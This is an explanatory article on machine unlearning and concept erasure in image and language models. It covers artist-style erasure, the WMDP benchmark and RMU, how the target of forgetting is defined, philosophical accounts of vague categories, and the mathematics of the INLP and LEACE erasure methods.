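# What counts as a single concept when a model is asked to forget it

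## What a request to forget asks of a model

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge or ability, usually called the target. The field developed around privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers wanted to know whether a company could remove one person's records from a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers now also try to make models forget copyrighted characters, artistic styles and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

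Consider a living painter who wants an image generator to stop imitating their style. Kelly McKernan is a standard case. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested their method on McKernan and four other modern names that Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, could reportedly imitate. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses the same five. (One of the five "artists" is *Ajin: Demi-Human*, which is a manga and anime series, so the category was loose from the start.)

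A request to forget McKernan's style leaves open whether the generator should still be able to imitate another painter with a similar style. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 people five real works by an artist plus one more picture, and asked how confident they were, from one to five, that the same artist had made it. Genuine works averaged 3.85, works by a different human artist with a similar style averaged 3.16, and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. The study is small, but the gap between genuine works and those by a similar artist is narrow, and much of what viewers took for one artist's style was also present in another's work.

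A request to forget an artist may also cover the wider movement and the things the artist liked to paint. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) judges the erasure of Van Gogh against a set of labels that includes "post-impressionist art", "sunflower painting" and "cypress trees". The set for Andy Warhol includes "Campbell's soup can". Soup cans are not specific to Warhol, so a generator that could no longer draw one would have lost more than his work.

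The painter's name and biography raise a separate problem. A model could stop producing the style and still answer questions about where the painter trained, and the request doesn't specify whether that is acceptable. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) raises a similar question by asking whether unlearning Joe Biden also means unlearning the colour of his cat.

Companies have already had to draw such lines. In March 2025, OpenAI made its new image generator refuse requests "in the style of a living artist", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. Studio styles were still allowed, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported, though ChatGPT sometimes blocked requests for the style of the animation studio Ghibli. Ghibli's best-known director, Hayao Miyazaki, was alive at the time. A refusal rule doesn't remove knowledge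 from the model, so this wasn't unlearning, but anyone who wanted a model to unlearn "living artists" would also have to decide whether to include studio styles.

### A list or a concept

The term "unlearning" covers two very different tasks. In data unlearning, the developer removes the influence of particular training records. The target is a list of records, such as certain photographs or one customer's messages. People may disagree about what belongs on the list, but once it exists, a program can check any record against it. One early scheme, SISA, splits the training data into N separate portions and trains a model on each. Deleting a record then means retraining only the model whose portion held it, which takes roughly 1/N of the computation needed to retrain them all. Nobody has to prove that the other models forgot the record, because they were never trained on it.

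Concept erasure removes a named concept from a model's outputs or internal representations. No list exists of the training data that makes up the concept, so somebody has to decide what belongs to it. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a style may come from a large and unknown part of the training data. Liu notes that an artist can provide samples of their work but can't gather everything of theirs on the internet, along with all its adaptations.

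Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, consider what a developer would have to delete to make a model forget Spiderman. The developer could delete every copyrighted image of Spiderman they can find and retrain the model, but the remaining data might include photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes, which still show the suit. To be safe, the developer could also delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the humanoid form, but that would leave little for the model to draw. Bogen and colleagues describe the trade-offs between these extremes as "difficult, if not arbitrary", which seems fair.

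Deleting records may not remove the concept, since models generalise from what remains. For example, the makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of its training data, and training took 150,000 hours of GPU time. Gandikota and colleagues then ran a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, and a detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the new model's images, compared with 796 for the older version 1.4. The count doesn't show whether the filter missed pictures or the model assembled nudity from what was left.

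A person with a legal right to deletion may gain nothing if a model only stops producing their details, because their records can still influence its weights.

Some researchers, including Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, therefore treat concept erasure as different from machine unlearning. They define a concept broadly, as any meaningful unit that the model can generate, and their examples include the Eiffel Tower, Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, violence and freedom. People are more likely to disagree about whether a picture shows freedom than about whether it contains the Eiffel Tower.

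### What there is to edit

A neural network has no entry for a painter that an engineer could look up and delete. It has weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and activations, the numbers the network computes for each input as that input passes through its layers. Each neuron, a single unit in a layer, contributes one activation, and a layer of a modern language model produces thousands of activations at once.

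That long row of numbers can be treated as the position of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which some property varies, so moving along it might make a picture more Baroque. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. It multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results, and checks which side of a threshold the total falls on. Researchers fit the coefficients on labelled examples. If a probe can separate McKernan pictures from the rest, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, although the network may not use it in that form.

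A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that a feature will match something a person can recognise, such as candlelight, even where a single neuron might not.

Xie and colleagues write that concept erasure methods typically assume concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the model, meaning that each concept occupies some part of the representation that the others don't depend on. If that holds for a target concept, an edit can remove it without damaging the others.

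The developer usually specifies the target with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should forget, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Neither set has to be complete, and neither can be when the target is a concept, so the unlearning method determines what happens to cases that the examples don't cover.

### How the methods work

Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent runs the adjustment backwards on the forget set. In the notation of Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, it maximises

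$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\,\log M(y \mid x)$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $M(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the continuation $y$ after the text $x$. The method is easy to implement and crude. The loss has no ceiling, so the procedure has no natural stopping point, and because the same weights also serve unrelated text, performance there falls as well. A common repair adds a second term that holds the model's predictions on the retain set close to what they were before.

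Representation misdirection goes to work on the activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the best-known version, RMU, which picks one layer of a language model and trains it on two demands at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h_{\text{old}}(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations at that layer. The left-hand term pushes the activations on forget text $x_f$ towards a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by $c$. The right-hand term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations on retain text $x_r$ close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Later layers then receive noise in place of usable information about, say, a virus. An earlier version, CUT, used a more meaningful target. It shifted activations by the difference between those for "You are a novice at bioterrorism"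 and those for the same sentence with "an expert" in place of "a novice".

The same paper introduced WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a test that much of the field now uses. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts' threat models guided the choice of content. A model that has forgotten the material should score about 25%, the same as guessing among four answers, and keep its scores on general tests.

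Image generators call for a different procedure. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and cleans it up in steps, predicting at each step which part of the current picture is noise, and the prompt steers those predictions. The method of Gandikota and colleagues, ESD, runs a frozen copy of the generator twice on the same half-finished picture, once with the prompt "Kelly McKernan" and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the name contributes. ESD then trains an editable copy to steer the opposite way whenever it receives the name:

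$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t)\big]$$

In this formula, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $x_t$ is the half-finished picture, $c$ is the prompt and $\eta$ is the strength of the push. The method takes a thousand small updates, and the developer supplies no images. The forget set is only a phrase, and the generator's own associations with that phrase determine the rest of what to forget.

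What the phrase covers also depends on which weights the developer allows ESD to change. The cross-attention weights let the words of the prompt influence the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues edited only those, Van Gogh's style disappeared when a prompt mentioned his name, and other artists' styles stayed nearly untouched. When they edited the remaining weights instead, aspects of Van Gogh disappeared from many other artists' styles too. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the developer is erasing a style or something closer to a name. Gandikota and colleagues recommend the cross-attention edit for artists and the broader edit for nudity, which has to be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

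Other researchers specify the target differently, which somewhat changes what the model is asked to forget. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that trains the target towards a broader category, so that McKernan's name might produce a generic painting. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) replaces the single phrase with 20 sets of prompts, using templates such as a work of art of a fox in McKernan's style.

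### Too little and too much

An attempt at forgetting can remove too little, so that the style comes back under another description, or too much. The second error is called collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or ability that the developer meant to keep. Reducing one error tends to worsen the other. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at strength $\eta = 1$, they removed 83% of cases and cut a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At strength 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at strength 10, 92% and 34%.

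Those figures are so clear-cut because the boundary was already set. An automatic detector classified which images counted as nudity, and the objects outside that category, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, are nothing like nudity.

It is less clear what counts as part of a painter's style. Suppose a developer tests an edited generator on 100 prompts, of which 40 name McKernan, 30 name painters with a similar manner and 30 name painters with very different styles. All 40 McKernan prompts lose the original style, and so do 20 of the prompts for similar painters. The same pictures can be scored in two ways, depending on whether the target includes the similar painters. If it doesn't, the edit missed nothing and damaged 20 of the 60 prompts it should have left alone. If it does, the edit missed 10 of 70 prompts and did no damage.

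Researchers get around this by naming specific artists. *SELECT* (2025) assigns 100 artists to erase and 100 to keep, and *A Concept is More Than a Word* checks McKernan's erasure against 24 other artists over 960 prompts. This produces a count, but it turns the concept back into a list, so an unlisted imitator of McKernan is counted neither as part of what should be erased nor as part of what should be kept.

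Li and colleagues met the same difficulty with dangerous knowledge. CUT lowered the score of Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions, and only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. But Zephyr's scores on MMLU's virology and computer security sections fell steeply. Li and colleagues concluded that the method "unlearns too much", which is surely right for introductory virology. However, nothing in the training data marked introductory virology as worth keeping. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles. The team had compiled biology and computing texts for this purpose, but found that the method performed better when the retain text looked nothing like the forget text. So the examples didn't show where to draw the line between the dangerous knowledge and the harmless knowledge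 closest to it.

Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several rounds to define a target, revising it as new forms of the harmful ability turn up, much as designers of reinforcement-learning agents rewrite a reward after an agent exploits a loophole. The same edited model can therefore pass in one round and fail in the next.

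## Ways to define the target, and three tests of a boundary

A developer has to write the target down before anyone can check it. Researchers do this in at least four ways: with a word or prompt, a set of examples, a classifier's verdict, or a node in a hierarchy plus everything below it. These definitions can cover quite different things even when they share a name.

### Four versions of "vehicle"

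Suppose a developer wants a model to forget vehicles. ESD works from a phrase, so it would need only the word "vehicle". The model would probably forget cars but might keep tractors, since people who want a tractor type "tractor" rather than "vehicle". Words are also ambiguous. When *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used a program to find the Wikipedia articles closest to Agent Orange, the herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, the nearest match was a music album.

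Defining the target with a set of examples removes that ambiguity but introduces another. If the forget set contains photographs of buses and bicycles, the unlearning method has to generalise from them, and they don't determine whether a tank is also part of the target.

Rinberg and colleagues define a concept as the set of facts that a binary classifier marks as belonging to it. They acknowledge that this sidesteps the question of what a concept is, and they leave the answer for each user to configure. The definition was enough for their purpose of measuring how damage from unlearning fades with distance from the target. But it allows any classifier, so it gives a developer no basis for choosing one. Classifiers could differ, for example, on whether Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat counts as a fact about vehicles.

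Hierarchies can group classes in unexpected ways, even though they look more objective. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled photographs, sorts 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. The superclass "vehicles 1" contains bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, and "vehicles 2" contains lawn-mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. A developer who deletes both will delete lawn-mowers, which few people would have had in mind. The smaller CIFAR-10 has no official hierarchy, so Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, made one by grouping classes that seemed similar. Their "vehicle" group contains cars and trucks, but aeroplanes are grouped with birds, and ships with horses.

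So a lawn-mower is a vehicle if the CIFAR-100 hierarchy defines the target, but probably not if the word "vehicle" does. Under the other two definitions, whether it counts depends on which examples or classifier the developer chose.

### When the label and the target differ

Most earlier experiments avoided this problem by asking an image classifier to forget one of the classes it had learned, so the label and the target were the same. Zhu and colleagues separately vary the labels the model learned to give and the target the developer has in mind. They always use the same forget set, photographs labelled "boy" and "girl" from CIFAR-100. The target is either boys and girls alone or the whole superclass "people", which also includes babies, men and women.

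They judge each result against a reference model, which they train from scratch without any photographs of the target. A model that has unlearned the target well should score close to the reference model, whatever that score is. The table gives percentage accuracy on photographs of the target, from the 2024 preprint. Fine-tuning means a little more ordinary training on everything outside the forget set. TARF is the team's own method.

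| Setting | Model's labels | Target | Reference model | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | TARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 100 classes | boys and girls | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Target mismatch | 100 classes | people | 0 | 58.6 | 22.1 | 0.3 |
| Model mismatch | 20 superclasses | boys and girls | 88.2 | 95.5 | 8.1 | 84.8 |
| Data mismatch | 20 superclasses | people | 0 | 90.8 | 7.0 | 0 |

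The reference model was trained without any photographs of boys or girls, yet it still classifies 88.2% of them as "people" because it learned that category from babies, men and women. Forgetting boys and girls properly should therefore leave the model able to do almost everything it could do with them before. Gradient ascent cuts the score to 8.1%, which would look like success if we measured only how much the model had lost.

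Gradient ascent also makes much the same edit in both of the 100-class settings, since the model and the forget set don't change. The averages imply that accuracy on babies, men and women fell to about 36%, compared with about 97% after fine-tuning. This is collateral damage if the target was boys and girls, but unfinished forgetting if the target was people. In the first setting, the loss barely affects the average accuracy on retained classes, which stays at 95%, because babies, men and women are only three of the 98 classes.

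TARF tries to work out the rest of the target from the model's own behaviour. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,k(t)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\tau(x,y,t)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the model's prediction error, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_u$ is all the other training data. The weight $k(t)$ shrinks as the procedure runs, and $\tau$ is a switch that takes the value 0 or 1 for each item.

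At the start, $\tau$ is 0 everywhere, so the method only runs gradient ascent on boys and girls. It then checks which other classes lost accuracy. Classes that lie close to the forget set in the model's activations tend to lose the most, which Zhu and colleagues call representation gravity. The method treats the classes that lost the most accuracy as hidden members of the target. It sets $\tau$ to 1 for the classes whose accuracy hardly changed and trains on those while the ascent continues, which separates the two groups. Finally, the ascent stops, and ordinary training restores what the model was supposed to keep.

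This works well in all four settings. TARF's average gap from the reference model was between 0.4 and 2.4 percentage points, compared with between 2.8 and 39.2 points for gradient ascent. The average covers four measures: accuracy on the target, accuracy on retained data, accuracy on new test pictures, and a test of whether an attacker can tell which pictures were in the training data.

In the target-mismatch setting, however, the developer has to specify how many of the remaining classes belong to the target. Even without the label "people", specifying that three more classes are missing supplies a good part of the definition.

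It also fails on some targets. Zhu and colleagues found that CIFAR-100's "fish" and "aquatic mammals" weren't separable enough to make suitable unlearning requests, because the classes that lost accuracy weren't reliably the ones in the same superclass. The biological distinction is clear, since dolphins are mammals and sharks are fish. But TARF can find the hidden part of a target when the model already groups it with the examples, and the model's groups need not match biological classification.

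### What the requester wanted

A developer can define the target precisely and still miss what the requester wanted. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*, distinguish three things people might mean by forgetting. The strongest is that the model never learned the material, or was retrained from scratch without it. A weaker version, which most unlearning methods aim for, is that the model learned the material and then lost it imperfectly. In the weakest version, the model keeps the material and a filter blocks it from coming out. GitHub chose this for its coding assistant Copilot, adding a filter for exact matches after Copilot had reproduced public code almost word for word.

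The artists who objected to Stable Diffusion wanted the strongest version, and asked Stability AI, the company behind the generator, to remove all their works from the training data. The company retrained without explicit images for version 2.0, but its founder confirmed that it left the artists' works in. Aslam and colleagues conclude that retraining was possible and that the company chose not to do it for the artists. That seems right, although the company would have had to find the works first.

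Artists may also have two complaints. One is that a company used their work without consent, which calls for data unlearning. The other is that strangers can now produce imitations, which calls for concept erasure. A developer may resolve one complaint without addressing the other.

Aslam and colleagues also imagine a man called Dorian, whom anonymous forum posts falsely accused of fraud. The posts are gone, but a language model trained on them repeats the accusation whenever someone types his name. Dorian wants the accusation removed but is happy for the model to know that he is a skilled gardener. The link between one name and one claim is about as narrow as a target can be, yet current methods can't assure him that no trace remains.

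Aslam and colleagues say a filter might not be enough for Dorian. They compare his case to a state that records its citizens' movements and promises never to look at the records. The citizens can reasonably object that the state shouldn't have the records at all. This comparison is persuasive for personal data, but much less so for knowledge of how to make a pathogen, where nobody has a claim against the model for knowing it and the only worry is that someone might extract it. Aslam and colleagues argue from stylised cases like Dorian's, so they can show that requests differ in what they require, but not how often real requesters want each thing.

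### Categories without definitions

Developers would have an easier time if every concept had a definition. On what philosophers and psychologists call the classical view, every concept does have one, made up of conditions that are each necessary for membership and together sufficient. For example, a whole number is prime if it is greater than 1 and has no divisors except 1 and itself, which settles every case. The psychologists Smith and Medin (1981), who reviewed theories of concepts, describe a concept as a summary that has to apply to every possible test case. Forgetting needs such a summary because users will send a model prompts that were not in any forget set.

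Most everyday concepts don't have such conditions. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for a feature common to all board games, card games and ball games, and found none. Some involve competition, some involve luck, and a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall may involve neither. He compared their overlapping similarities to those in a family, whose members may share a nose or a walk without all sharing any one trait. A forget set made of chess and draughts would therefore be a poor guide to the boundary of "game".

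In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues showed that categories also have better and worse members. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, and typical members tend to share more attributes with the rest of the category. On this account, people compare a new item with a prototype, roughly an average member, and accept it if it is similar enough. A prototype gives a category a centre, but someone still has to decide how similar an item must be to belong.

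The sorites paradox shows how awkward that decision is. An editor could change a painting in Kelly McKernan's style into a plain passport photograph over 1,000 steps, each too small for anyone to notice. If one picture is in the style, it seems that the next must be too. Applied 1,000 times, that rule implies that the passport photograph is in McKernan's style. Some philosophers respond that membership comes in degrees. Others say that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is, which wouldn't help a developer even if true. A classifier with a threshold will produce a boundary, perhaps between pictures 611 and 612, but the developer would still need a reason for putting it there.

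A category can have blurred edges without being arbitrary. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. The members of a species share anatomy, diet and behaviour because of common descent and interbreeding, even though an individual can lack any one of the usual traits and intermediate cases exist. If Boyd is right, the properties of a vague target may still occur together in the training data, and a network that learns to predict the data well may learn the cluster. His account also suggests a difficulty for unlearning, because the mechanism behind a cluster often explains its neighbours as well. For example, much of what explains how one virus copies itself applies to many others.

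### How far people agree

Psychologists have measured how blurred the edges of categories are. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 Princeton undergraduates 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged. The same students answered again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale up to 10.

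When asked what counts as furniture, the students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about clear members such as a chair and unrelated items such as a cucumber. For items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers from one session to the next. For one item with a typicality rating of 9.42, only 2% of answers went against the majority. For another, rated 6.92, 47% did, which is nearly an even split.

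People were considerably more consistent with themselves than with each other. A developer could therefore get a steadier boundary by having one person label everything, but it would reflect only that person's judgment, and they might change some of their labels a month later. Koriat and Sorka (2015) list other studies, published between 1979 and 2009, that found inconsistency between people and within one person.

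Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 data and found a pattern in the disagreement. The chance that people said an item belonged to a category mostly rose with its typicality along a single curve, as it would if people accepted any item above a similarity threshold that varied a little between people and occasions. The exceptions included unfamiliar words, things people associate with a category without counting them as members, and animals such as whales, which look like one kind of thing but technically belong to another. TARF also had trouble with "fish" and "aquatic mammals", though an image classifier can use only the animal's appearance.

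These were students sorting household words. Specialists judging their own field might do better, since a virologist can probably say more precisely than a student what counts as virology. But developers often ask a harder question, such as whether a paragraph would help someone misuse virology, which has no textbook definition.

### Agreement, separability and independence

People can mean several things when they say a concept has a clear boundary. This reference sorts the evidence using three tests of its own, which aren't standard in the field.

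- **Agreement.** Informed judges who work separately put the same items inside the target, and do so again if someone asks them later. A borderline case is an item on which they disagree. McCloskey and Glucksberg's design measures this directly.
- **Separability.** The model encodes what is inside the target apart from what is outside. A typical check is to fit a linear probe on some labelled items and see whether it sorts new ones correctly, especially ones near the edge. Telling viruses from violins is not much of a test.
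- **Independence.** A developer can remove what is inside the target without harming what is outside. To check this, the developer edits the model and measures the outside again, starting with the closest neighbours.

Independence is the hardest of these to rule out. One clean removal is enough to establish it, whereas a messy removal may only mean that the method was bad. In the 100-class model, gradient ascent on boys and girls badly damaged the classes for babies, men and women, which might suggest that the five can't come apart. Yet fine-tuning drove accuracy on boys and girls to almost nothing and left the other three at about 97%. The damage came from the method. (Accuracy is also a thin measure of removal, since a model can stop giving a label and still carry the information internally.)

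A target can pass one test and fail another. For example, the target might be every true statement about whether a particular number is prime. This target passes the agreement test, because the definition of a prime decides every case, but it fails the independence test, because primality follows from ordinary arithmetic. A model that can multiply can work out that 91 is 7 times 13, and therefore not prime, even if its developer has removed every sentence that mentions the fact. To reliably prevent this, the developer would have to damage the model's multiplication or division, and with them a great deal of harmless mathematics.

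The opposite combination is also possible, with poor agreement but good separability and perhaps good independence. People disagree about where informal writing begins, but a language model could still encode formality along a single direction in its activations, with legal contracts at one end and text messages at the other. A probe could then place new texts accurately along that direction, and a developer might be able to remove the differences along it without affecting the model's knowledge of chemistry. The judges would still have to choose where along it "informal" starts.

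The tests are partly connected, because fitting a probe and measuring collateral damage both require someone to label items as inside or outside the concept. Where judges disagree, both results depend on whose labels the researcher used, so a probe that scores 95% may have learned one annotator's habits.

### Whether vague words are good enough

Vague terms cause little trouble in ordinary life. People buy furniture without settling whether a bookend is furniture, and laws use words like "reasonable". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. It works anyway, because a court can decide the unclear cases if someone raises them. On this view, requiring exact boundaries before unlearning sets a standard that no other human rule has to meet.

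A court can wait for a case to arise before deciding it, but once a developer releases an edited model, it will produce something for every prompt about a toy car. Deletion therefore settles every case at once, including borderline cases, most of which nobody considered when choosing the forget set. Someone who disagrees with the result can't easily get it changed, either. A developer can revise a filter in an afternoon, but to restore lost knowledge they have to retrain the model or go back to the old weights.

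Deletion forces an outcome on every case, but that outcome can be partial. A model can lose most of its ability on central items and a little on borderline ones. Rinberg and colleagues found that losses mostly shrank with distance from the target. If membership in a concept comes in degrees, a graded loss may fit the concept better than a sharp cut.

How much the boundary matters depends on what lies near it. If a developer removes nudity from an image generator and spoils some pictures of swimwear, most users will put up with it. A biology tutoring model that can no longer explain vaccines reliably is much worse, because students need correct answers about vaccines even if the topic is a borderline case.

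## Erasing a labelled attribute: what the mathematics guarantees

The easiest case to analyse is one where someone has already decided every borderline item and labelled each example for the attribute to remove. The labels settle the agreement test by stipulation. The remaining questions are whether a developer can remove the attribute completely and what else is removed with it. Researchers have theorems as well as experiments on these questions.

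Most of this work edits representations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The representations are usually word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) or a language model's activations for a short text, and the attribute is often gender. For example, a company that ranks job applications by computer might want to remove gender from the representation of each CV first.

### One direction at a time

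An early approach subtracted a direction that researchers picked by hand, such as the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found that gender occupied dozens or even hundreds of directions, so they used classifiers to find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to predict the attribute and then deletes the direction that the probe relies on. If the probe's weights are $w$, each representation $x$ becomes

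$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every example, so it can no longer predict the attribute. Another probe might still predict it using a different direction, so the procedure repeats until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to erase gender from a set of English word embeddings, using the 7,500 most masculine words, the 7,500 most feminine words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier separated the masculine words from the feminine ones perfectly before erasure, and with 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. A small neural network, which can combine an embedding's numbers in ways that a weighted sum can't, still reached 85.0%. The team expected this because they had only tried to block linear classifiers.

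*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection gave protection comparable to that of the thirty-five rounds. This projection removes the difference between the average masculine and the average feminine word. It also disturbed the remaining embeddings less, as fewer words changed their nearest neighbours.

A more serious problem is that a probe may rely on the wrong features. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider a representation that stores profession in one set of numbers and gender in another. They prove that a probe for gender can put weight on profession even when the gender numbers alone would give 100% accuracy. A common training method finds the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. If profession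 also predicts gender among those examples, putting some weight on profession widens the gap.

Suppose the probe puts a weight of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender. Deleting that direction leaves only the combination 0.8 × profession − 0.6 × gender. The edit has destroyed part of the information about profession and left the rest mixed with gender. Further rounds remove more information about both.

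Kumar and colleagues checked this on a classifier that detects number words such as "fifteen". They trained it not to use sentence length, then ran INLP to remove sentence length from its representation. The edit should have made no difference, but the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to 50%, and it fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. Stopping early didn't help, because the first few rounds made the classifier start depending on length. The proof assumes a fixed representation and one particular training rule, but they saw similar damage on three real datasets without imposing those assumptions.

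This also undermines a popular way of interpreting models, in which researchers used INLP to remove a concept and took any fall in accuracy as evidence that the model had relied on it. Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy also fell in a model that did not rely on the removed concept.

### The condition that LEACE enforces

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, dropped the trained probe and worked from averages. Their theorem concerns linear predictors, which multiply a representation $X$ by a table of weights $A$ and add a constant $b$. A loss function penalises each prediction according to how far it is from the label $Z$. The theorem requires the loss to be convex, meaning the penalty for the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the logistic loss used to train many classifiers are convex, but a count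 of mistakes is not.

The theorem is that these three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The mean of the representation is the same in every class, so $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for every class $i$.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor. By convexity, its average penalty on a class is at least the penalty for its average prediction there. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction is just its prediction for the class mean. So

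$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+AX,\,Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\,Z)\big]$$

and the last expression is the loss of a constant guess, since $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is a single fixed point. In the other direction, suppose the means differ. A predictor can then start from the best constant guess, lean slightly towards the difference between the means, and get a lower logistic loss.

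Many edits would make the class means equal, including one that sends every representation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that does so while moving the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance. Its formula is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big), \qquad W = \big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the representation and $^{+}$ marks an inverse, or the nearest substitute if none exists. It works in five steps:

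1. Subtract the overall mean from $x$.
2. Multiply by $W$. This step, called whitening, stretches and squeezes the data until every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate.
3. Apply $P$, which keeps only the part lying in directions that covary with the label (the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between representation and label).
4. Multiply by $W^{+}$ to undo the whitening.
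5. Subtract the result from the original $x$.

For a yes-or-no attribute, this amounts to forming the best linear estimate of the label and subtracting from each coordinate whatever that estimate predicts. LEACE removes only one direction in this case. It removed 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early language model with 768 activations per word. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, and a probe could still predict the part of speech better than chance.

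Belrose and colleagues also removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, when the team retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, the classifier could use whatever information the edit had left behind, and the gap rose again to 0.158.

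A small edit can also do a lot of harm if the model needs the attribute. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its error at predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Nouns and verbs are about as well defined as any target in this literature, but English is hard to predict without telling them apart. Independence therefore fails here, at least for this method, and better labels wouldn't fix it.

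### A worked example

Suppose a model's representation consists of two numbers, $(T, N)$, where $T$ is the target and $N$ is a neighbour that the developer wants to keep. Each is +1 or −1 equally often, and their correlation is 0.8, so they agree in 90% of examples.

The representation contains $T$, so the best linear estimate of $T$ is $T$ itself. LEACE subtracts from each coordinate the part that $T$ predicts, which is all of the first coordinate and $0.8T$ of the second. This leaves $(0,\; N - 0.8T)$.

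| $T$ | $N$ | Share of examples | What remains, $N - 0.8T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 45% | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 45% | −0.2 |
| −1 | +1 | 5% | 1.8 |
| +1 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |

The remaining number averages 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0 when $T$ is +1, and it also averages 0 when $T$ is −1. The class means are equal, so the theorem applies and no linear predictor of $T$ can beat a constant guess on a convex loss.

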